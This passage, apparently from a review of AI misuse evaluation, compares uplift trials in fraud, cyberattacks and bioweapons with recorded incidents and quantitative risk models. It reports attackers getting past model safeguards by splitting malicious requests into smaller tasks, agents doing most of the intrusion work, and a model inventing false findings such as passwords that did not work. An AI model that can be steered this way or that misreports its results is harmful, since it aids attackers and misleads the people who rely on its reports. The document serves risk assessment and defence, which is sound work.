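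Several features of the study make the size of the gap uncertain. The human partners had only six hours of training and participated as part of their job, whereas many real scammers have months of practice. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. Of the 32 people who started the main study, ten dropped out, though Gressel and colleagues report that their reasons were unrelated to the study.

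Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The researchers kept every conversation platonic, monitored the chats for distress and told participants the truth at the end. These precautions were necessary, but because of them the 46% measures compliance with a small favour, not the rate of successful fraud.

### Fake sites and automation

All three experiments measured persuasive text, which any good chatbot can write. A code model is more relevant to the other parts of a fraud, such as building fake websites, collecting details about targets, sending messages and managing many conversations at once.

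Heiding and colleagues measured part of this. Their tool searched the web for information about each participant and wrote a profile, which was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and inaccurate in 4%. But the researchers had built the tool themselves, and participants had already given them their affiliation and field. The trial does not show how much a code model would help a fraudster build such a system. The researchers also cite studies in which language models generated phishing websites, but those studies tested the models' capabilities and did not measure what people could build without a model.

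A code model may help scammers least with building fake websites. A trafficking victim who had worked in a scam compound told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200 online. The researchers also mapped one division of about 300 people, where 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, mostly by text. Automating that work could save scammers far more than a free website would. No published trial appears to have given some would-be fraudsters a code model and compared what they built with the work of a control group.

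### Novice attackers with chatbots

In an early experiment on cyberattacks, Meta asked 62 volunteers from its staff, half of them security experts, to attack a practice system for an hour without a language model (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). They then spent an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole attack.

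Everyone used the model second, so practice in the first hour may have made it look more helpful than it was. But some volunteers may have had to hurry in the second hour because of meetings. Choosing the order at random would have balanced both effects. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the model is so old.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at the research organisation RAND and commissioned by UK AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, about half of them with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three complete attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds.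 Most of the trial's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant.

An 18-point effect would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily miss it. Suppose half the participants were novices, split evenly between the groups, and about half of those novices finished the chain. The margin of error would then be about 22 points.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbots helped novices get started, by providing basic skills, motivation or both. If they are right, the main danger from chatbots of that generation was that more people might attempt attacks, not that each attempt was much more likely to succeed.

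*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) compared novices given AI-written code with novices who had only the internet. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, the 38 participants got 0.88 steps further on average with the code (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, based on the effect in each task, estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would outperform a random person without it. The interval for that estimate (46% to 72%) includes 50%, which would mean no effect. The evidence for uplift is therefore moderate, and the conclusion depends partly on the method of analysis.

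Weaker performers gained the most in this study, and the RAND trial hints at the same pattern. A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained the most from agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. But the organisers apparently did not assign agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways. Managing an agent during a difficult contest may also take more skill than using code someone else has prepared.

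### When an agent does the work

Coding agents quickly made the RAND trial out of date. A month after it was published, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts required no real knowledge of security, and the researchers intervened only when a process stalled.

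In one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target system, which saved time and money. A fresh attack might therefore cost somewhat more. The targets also had no defenders to notice the intrusion.

This was a capability test without human participants, so it does not measure uplift directly. But almost nobody in the original trial finished the harder chains, so if novices could install and start the agent without trouble, their uplift on those chains would be close to the agent's own success rate. Whether they could is the main question left for a human trial, and there is very little evidence on it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) studied how agents help beginners with security puzzles, but it had only one participant, an undergraduate.

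### Planning trials in biology and other weapons fields

Developers study weapons uplift mainly through planning trials, in which non-experts write a plan and specialists grade it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 with novices found notable uplift on the acquisition of biological weapons. This finding contributed to the stricter safety level that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4. But the paper also notes that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, some with eight to ten people.

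*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger planning trial at Amazon on a model the company had not yet released. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its 527 participants had limited training in the relevant science. One group planned without the model, then revised the plan with it on a second day. Another group had no access to the model, and a third had access from the start. This design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one. The specialists who graded the plans did not know which ones the model had influenced.

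An uplift counted as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its filters, and the revised model stayed below the thresholds in a repeat test.

The double requirement reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. If each comparison had a 70% chance of detecting an effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 49% of the time. This matters for the chemical results, where the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans but Amazon did not count this as material uplift.

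The trial also shows that a capability score can be misleading. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. One possible reason is that people planning a chemical attack could find equally useful material online.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, including virology troubleshooting questions. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Only ten participants had no science background, and they answered most of the question sets.

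The models often did better alone than the novices using them. This suggests that part of the uplift came from people passing on the models' answers, and that people sometimes rejected or spoiled good ones. On tasks like these, a high uplift figure adds little information beyond an ordinary knowledge test.

Laboratory trials are much rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. The sample is far too small to estimate an effect, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.

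The largest laboratory trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). From June to August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that model how someone might produce a virus from its genetic sequence, ending with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They received goals but no procedures, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

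The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers added an analysis of all the tasks together and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a doubling.

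### Why written and laboratory results differ

Zhang and colleagues found roughly a fourfold gain, while Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of less than 1.5-fold. Differences between models are unlikely to explain this gap, because both groups of novices used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Differences between the tasks are a better explanation.

A model can produce a written answer by itself, and the novice only has to copy it. In a laboratory, the novice must also handle equipment, keep samples free of contamination and notice when cells look unhealthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Watching someone do a procedure may teach these skills better than reading about it.

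Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have caught these mistakes. Participants with models ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. In the Los Alamos pilot, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

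Specialists who grade a written plan have to guess which of its flaws would make it fail. They can catch a missing step, but they cannot tell whether the person who wrote the plan would contaminate a sample. A novice may also look less capable in a planning trial than in a laboratory trial, where someone with weeks of access to a model can ask it about each new problem. Planning trials can show whether a model improves people's ideas, but their scores are not probabilities of building a working weapon.

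### Small samples and rare success

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Had those forecasts been right, about 75 people in each group would have been enough. But the tasks proved much harder, and when success is rare, a trial needs many more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, the number needed in each group is roughly

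n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The table shows how many people a trial would need to detect a doubling of the success rate.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | About 40 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | About 320 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

At the 6.6% rate in the laboratory trial, the researchers would have needed about four times as many people to detect a doubling. The most dangerous tasks are likely to be near the bottom of the table, where a trial of this kind becomes impractical. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a small trial of a hard task is therefore weak reassurance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, recommends that developers make clear what an experiment does and does not have the power to show.

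A trial can also understate uplift if people in the control group use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may use chatbots at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

### Volunteers, ethics and delay

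Volunteers differ from criminals in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A committed attacker may persist for months, recruit helpers and practise with the model, while a participant paid by the hour may lose interest. But university students may learn faster than the average would-be attacker. Amazon gave its participants a profile of an imaginary attacker to help them play the part, but a profile cannot reproduce a real attacker's motivation.

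An average can hide a large effect on the few people who matter most. Suppose a model makes no difference to 98% of would-be attackers but enables the most persistent 2% to succeed. The average uplift would be only two percentage points, too small for any of these trials to detect reliably, but if 10,000 people tried, 200 more would succeed.

For ethical reasons, researchers have to replace the harmful outcome with something safe, such as an app installation, a harmless virus or a plan that nobody carries out. The laboratory trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it provides no evidence about whether a model would help with those steps.

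Trials also differ in whether they leave the model's safeguards on. Hong and colleagues turned the safety filters off, while the RAND study left them on. In the RAND study, half of the people with AI got refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times, so the result reflects both the models' ability and the effect of their safeguards.

Delay may be the most serious problem for release decisions. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. A developer that waited for such a trial would hold back a finished model for months, and one that relied on the previous trial would be using evidence about older models. The comparison between chatbots and Claude Code suggests that such evidence could be badly misleading.

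### Getting more from each trial

Counting intermediate steps makes a trial more informative when few people finish. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the group with AI models was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was finishing the DNA assembly task, so better early progress did not always lead to more finished work. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. Partial progress matters most if an attacker could complete the remaining steps with more time or hire someone else to do them.

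Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments and letting every participant attempt each segment, even after failing the previous one, so that researchers can see where a model helps. They also argue that uplift studies should drop formal significance tests and focus on detailed observation. That advice is sensible for a ten-person pilot meant to find out why people get stuck. It is less suitable for a trial used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because developers could interpret ambiguous observations in the way that suits them.

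Reusing tasks can reduce the delay. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of uplift trials. Their suggested remedies include standard libraries of tasks and test systems with recorded versions, so that later results remain comparable. In RAND's second study, the researchers reused challenges and human results they already had, and testing a new agent cost less than $20 in model fees. Even if an agent fails such a test alone, a trial with people is still necessary, because a person and an agent may succeed together where neither could alone.

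## Misuse recorded after release

Records of misuse involve real offenders and victims, whereas uplift trials use volunteers in place of criminals. But the records have no control group, and they include only what somebody noticed and chose to publish.

### Where the records come from

The most detailed accounts of misuse come from model developers, who can examine what people do with their hosted products. Security firms work from the traces attackers leave on their own servers or on victims' systems. Governments issue warnings and sometimes confirm or deny a breach. Fraud statistics count victims and losses, but a victim usually can't tell whether a model wrote the scam messages.

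Several groups collect these reports in databases. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 attacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026, in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. Some involved faked voices and videos, and others involved coding agents. The database grades 146 attacks as confirmed, but a statement from the model's developer, backed by the developer's own data, can be enough for that grade. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 attacks, and only 119 entries name the model.

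The count rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Some of this increase may come from greater attention. If there were 1,000 real attacks in each period, for example, the count would rise this much if the share detected and published went from 8% to 17.7%. The share of recorded attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself also rose, from 16% to 45%. Greater attention alone explains that change less well, although publishers may prefer to write about such cases.

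### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code looked for targets, helped break into networks, analysed the stolen files, worked out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic gave no percentage for the model's share of the work and did not report whether anyone paid. The ransom notes in the report were simulations, so outsiders had little evidence to check.

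Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the success rate was about 10% to 17%.

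Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently, which is the best-known figure from the case. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. The share depends heavily on how the work is measured. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, the person contributed about 4% of the time. But those minutes included the decision to go ahead with the attack, and people had also chosen the target. None of these measures shows how many intrusions would have failed without the model.

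Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outsiders could check

Some researchers urged caution about the espionage report because it had little independent validation, according to the training company AI CERTs. This criticism is fair because Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could have searched for in their own records. Anthropic also named no victims, but that is normal.

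Other organisations' records of the case do not fill this gap. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the campaign as having caused actual harm. But the monitor relied on press articles, at least one of which repeated the 80% to 90% figure, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

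In Anthropic's defence, it had acknowledged from the start that it could see only how Claude was used. It also disclosed the invented findings, which it would probably have left out of a report meant only to advertise the model. Its later publications only partly address the criticism. In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave the group the maximum score on Anthropic's own risk scale, but it relied on the company's data. Anthropic's next large threat report, in September 2026, did include technical indicators for several newer cases. Even so, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company's claims could not be verified.

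Security firms can have reasons to publicise a doubtful breach, but official statements don't always settle the matter either, because a government can have reasons to deny a real one. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) records a theft of government data with Claude's help, although the Mexican authorities denied it. The entry's explanation is labelled "AI generated" and cites a report and expert analysis.

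### Cyberattacks in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The table summarises four of the report's cyber cases.

| Attackers | Work done with AI | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to Russia | Much of the operation, from building tools to stealing data, while people chose targets | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from one |
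| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in one theft | Took data belonging to about 200 corporate customers of a software company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Reconnaissance and searches for new flaws, some of it unattended | Targeted about 50 organisations and took personal data from at least two |
| One French-speaking activist | Reconnaissance, code review and tool-building | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

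The evidence for these outcomes comes mainly from Anthropic's own investigation. Microsoft separately described one of the Russian-linked group's methods in July 2026, which supports part of that account. The activist's case is unusual because it allows a success rate to be calculated, about one in three, but Anthropic would have been less likely to publish it if the attacks had failed.

An attack in which AI does a large share of the work does not necessarily cause a large amount of harm. Anthropic noted that people had directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. Greater AI autonomy mainly made attacks cheaper and let attackers run more of them at once.

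Security firms and journalists have reported other cases with coding agents. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes thefts from four organisations by attackers who used Claude Code. Abdullahi's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) describes a group that reportedly used the coding tool Cursor to speed up parts of its attacks. The security firm TrendAI analysed three more campaigns, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

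The RAND studies left open whether novices can get a coding agent to carry out a whole attack. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an inexperienced attacker had breached 14 companies while the agents did the hands-on work. So at least one novice could do it, though he made serious mistakes. The case doesn't show how often novices succeed, because nobody counted those who tried the same thing and failed.

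Guru and colleagues conducted a broader study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code, and 67% had sought help developing malware. Only 6.5% had used a model to move between machines inside a victim's network, but this kind of movement was the strongest sign of a high-risk user.

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also selected only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone for all attackers. Their risk score adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score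 highly without a successful attack.

### Scams and surveillance

In the largest scam in Anthropic's September report, a Chinese studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used over 4,700 AI personas to chat with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep the conversations going. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. The studio advertised the service as fully human and hired real people for video calls.

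This case can only partly replace a trial of how much a code model helps fraudsters. It shows that a criminal business used one model for both the software and the conversations, but not how long the studio would have needed without Claude. Anthropic also gave no total for the users' losses.

Two OpenAI reports describe smaller parts of the same trade. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men, using both manual prompts and an automated chatbot. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian operation, which ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. OpenAI began that investigation after a tip from WhatsApp and might otherwise have missed the operation or found it later. Both cases concern ChatGPT more than coding tools.

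Several other recorded cases involve surveillance. According to Anthropic, a consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a state system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies used Claude to build software for identifying and profiling Iranians. These cases are among the clearest examples of harm from programming ability itself, because the users wanted working software rather than advice or persuasive text.

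### Weapons and biological research

Recorded misuse now also includes weapons design, which had been only hypothetical. Anthropic reported six cases involving conventional weapons. Four concerned weapons software or design, and the other two concerned procurement and intelligence gathering.

In the most advanced case, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, since its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic had no evidence that they produced a working weapon, but could see only part of their programme. In another case, a Russian team wrote software for a drone swarm, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards.

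These records describe the software in detail but include little about what happened to the weapons, and Anthropic is their only source. They are still better evidence that people seek this kind of help than the earlier refusal tests and expert predictions.

The biological cases are more ambiguous. Anthropic described five research projects on dangerous viruses or toxins whose scientists had evaded its regional restrictions, but it did not claim that any of them intended harm. Without evidence of intent, these cases do not count as intentional harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further than Anthropic and stated that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian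 science.

### Did the release tests measure what people later misused?

A case can rarely be compared with the system card for the model involved. Anthropic's accounts of the two 2025 attacks name only Claude and Claude Code, and its September report mostly names model families, such as Opus and Sonnet, rather than specific versions. The comparison therefore has to be between kinds of test and kinds of misuse.

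Exploit benchmarks measure a skill that most of the recorded attackers did not need. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique, and many began with stolen passwords or unpatched systems. Cyber ranges test something closer to what these attackers did. The exception is the Chinese-speaking group, whose automated search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, the kind of work exploit benchmarks measure.

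Capability tests also tend to miss the weakness that troubled the espionage group, the model's false reports of success. Automatic graders give no credit for a false report, but they usually don't penalize it either. A model that solves 20% of tasks and reports failure on the rest gets the same score as one that solves 20% and reports success on all of them. The second model is much less useful to an attacker, who has no grader and must check every claim.

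Refusal tests can accurately predict a model's refusals and still fail to predict misuse. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, close to the 89% that Opus 5 later refused in Anthropic's coding test. But its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks, and the user still got help building spyware. OpenAI listed this problem among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, five months after Anthropic had detected the espionage group splitting tasks the same way.

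The dating apps would have been even harder to catch by testing single requests. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed how the studio deceived its users or made money from them. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. A grader who saw only one of these exchanges might well have marked it acceptable.

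The tests for conventional weapons came after the misuse. Anthropic developed evaluations of drone engineering and of locating people from fragmentary information alongside its September report. It described the results as "consistent progress" but gave no scores in that report.

The biological cases allow a closer comparison because Anthropic named some of the models. One researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments on a dangerous virus. Anthropic had tested other 2025 models, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and judged them well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It judged that the researcher had received mostly clerical help, which fits those results. But Anthropic made both judgements, and it made the second without comparing the researcher's work with what they could have done alone.

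In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through by design, because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were trained scientists working on new compounds. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. Members of the Yemeni cell, for example, already had hardware and expertise, so a test with novices would have shown little about how much Claude could help them.

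### Cases that nobody sees

Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and the most careful users are the hardest to detect. Misuse may also continue unrecorded after a developer bans an account. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virus researchers covert access to the company's models, but the operator returned within days.

Developers also decide which cases to publish. They have reasons to make their models look powerful and their investigators vigilant, but also to play down the damage. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the data in its incident tracker. Undetected cases make the total too low, while a preference for publishing striking cases probably makes the typical attack look more automated than it is. Anyone who uses incident counts to estimate losses has to allow for both errors.

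Developers of downloadable models cannot see most misuse of them. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's Claude account did not shut it down. A Chinese weapons researcher used a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Anthropic learned of both cases only because the users had also used Claude. A lack of recorded incidents involving an open code model such as StarCoder is therefore very weak evidence that nobody misuses it.

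Even when investigators find an attack, they may not be able to tell whether AI was responsible. In May 2026, the software registry RubyGems removed more than 500 packages after a malicious campaign that researchers linked to OpenAI agents. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI confirmed that its platform was involved but had not verified the claims about the uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that AI had written the packages.

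Identifying the user and the model can be just as difficult. Several groups in the September report used stolen access keys, which made their activity look like that of the keys' owners. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. A criminal among those customers would have believed he was using Kimi, and an investigator who found Kimi in his records would have blamed the wrong model.

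## Estimates of harm built from test results

Neither test scores nor incident records measure how much extra harm a model would cause in a year, which is the figure a release decision needs most. Several research groups have tried to estimate it by combining capability scores with data on attackers and victims, and by asking experts to fill the gaps. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, several firms also use threat models for a more modest purpose, mapping the routes to harm so they can choose tests and safeguards.

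### From a score to an annual loss

The usual starting point is a product of four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

A model can change any of the four factors. It may enable new people to attack, let existing attackers try more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or help attackers reach richer victims. Because the factors multiply, small changes can have a large combined effect. If a model raised all four by 20%, expected harm would rise by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. A test that measured only the chance of success would show only a 20% increase.

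Khlaaf and colleagues graded Codex's hazards by probability and severity, but this kind of calculation needs four actual quantities, and a benchmark score is not one of them. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call capabilities "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". In their pilot study, they showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks and asked how likely attackers would be to complete one step of an attack with a model that could solve each task.

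### SaferAI's estimate for ransomware

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, then extended this approach to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. They published the full baseline for one scenario, ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In it, a group of about ten criminals breaks in through a flaw in public-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands payment.

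The researchers first estimated the losses without any significant help from AI.

| Factor | Best estimate | Low to high | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Reports on the ransomware trade |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staff time, past attacks, income needed |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | – | Product of estimates for each step |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000 |
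| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Survey by the security firm Sophos |

Each number depends on a lot of judgement. To count the groups, the researchers started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger operator. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people and that 40% of the groups attack companies of this size. They then assumed that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of these get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

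The 6.4% combines estimates such as a 65% chance of spreading through the network and an 80% chance of completing the encryption. Multiplying everything together gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Next, the researchers linked the factors to two benchmarks: Cybench, the academic set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They used the hardest task a model could solve as the measure of its ability. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the uncertain factors at five levels of ability. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop, then estimated again.

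The human panel's estimates for one scenario, involving ransomware, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructing it to answer as five different kinds of specialist. They also had Claude estimate the ransomware scenario so they could compare its answers with the panel's.

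Finally, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. The table shows the results of 100,000 runs with the simulated experts. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

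| Quantity | With the best models of late 2025 | With a model that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Expected annual loss | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

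The $1 million difference between the $102 million baseline and the $103 million estimate doesn't measure the harm AI added, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. These methods can give very different results. For the late-2025 models, the most likely success rates for the individual steps multiply to about 11%, but the most likely success rate for the whole attack is 1.6%, because a low draw at any one step lowers the whole product.

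Murray and colleagues compared average losses with and without AI. The late-2025 models raised the average loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in invoice fraud, where the simulated experts expected AI to help amateurs research their targets and write personalised emails. For the ransomware scenario, the human panel expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

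Average losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing some of the highest values. At least part of the fall is therefore probably an artefact of the method.

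In this work, "late 2025" means a model that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. OpenAI has since stopped using its own capture-the-flag challenges because they were saturated, so the right-hand column is probably closer to today's best models. The method has no setting for a model more capable than the two benchmarks can measure.

### Looking for the expensive step

Google DeepMind's approach needs fewer guesses because it does not try to calculate a total loss. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or skill. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

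Suppose that an attack costs $100,000, of which $80,000 goes on finding and exploiting a flaw. If a model halves that $80,000, the total falls to $60,000. If it instead halves the other $20,000, the total falls only to $90,000. An attacker who expects to earn $70,000 on average would go ahead in the first case but not the second, so a saving at the most expensive stage could make a previously unprofitable attack common.

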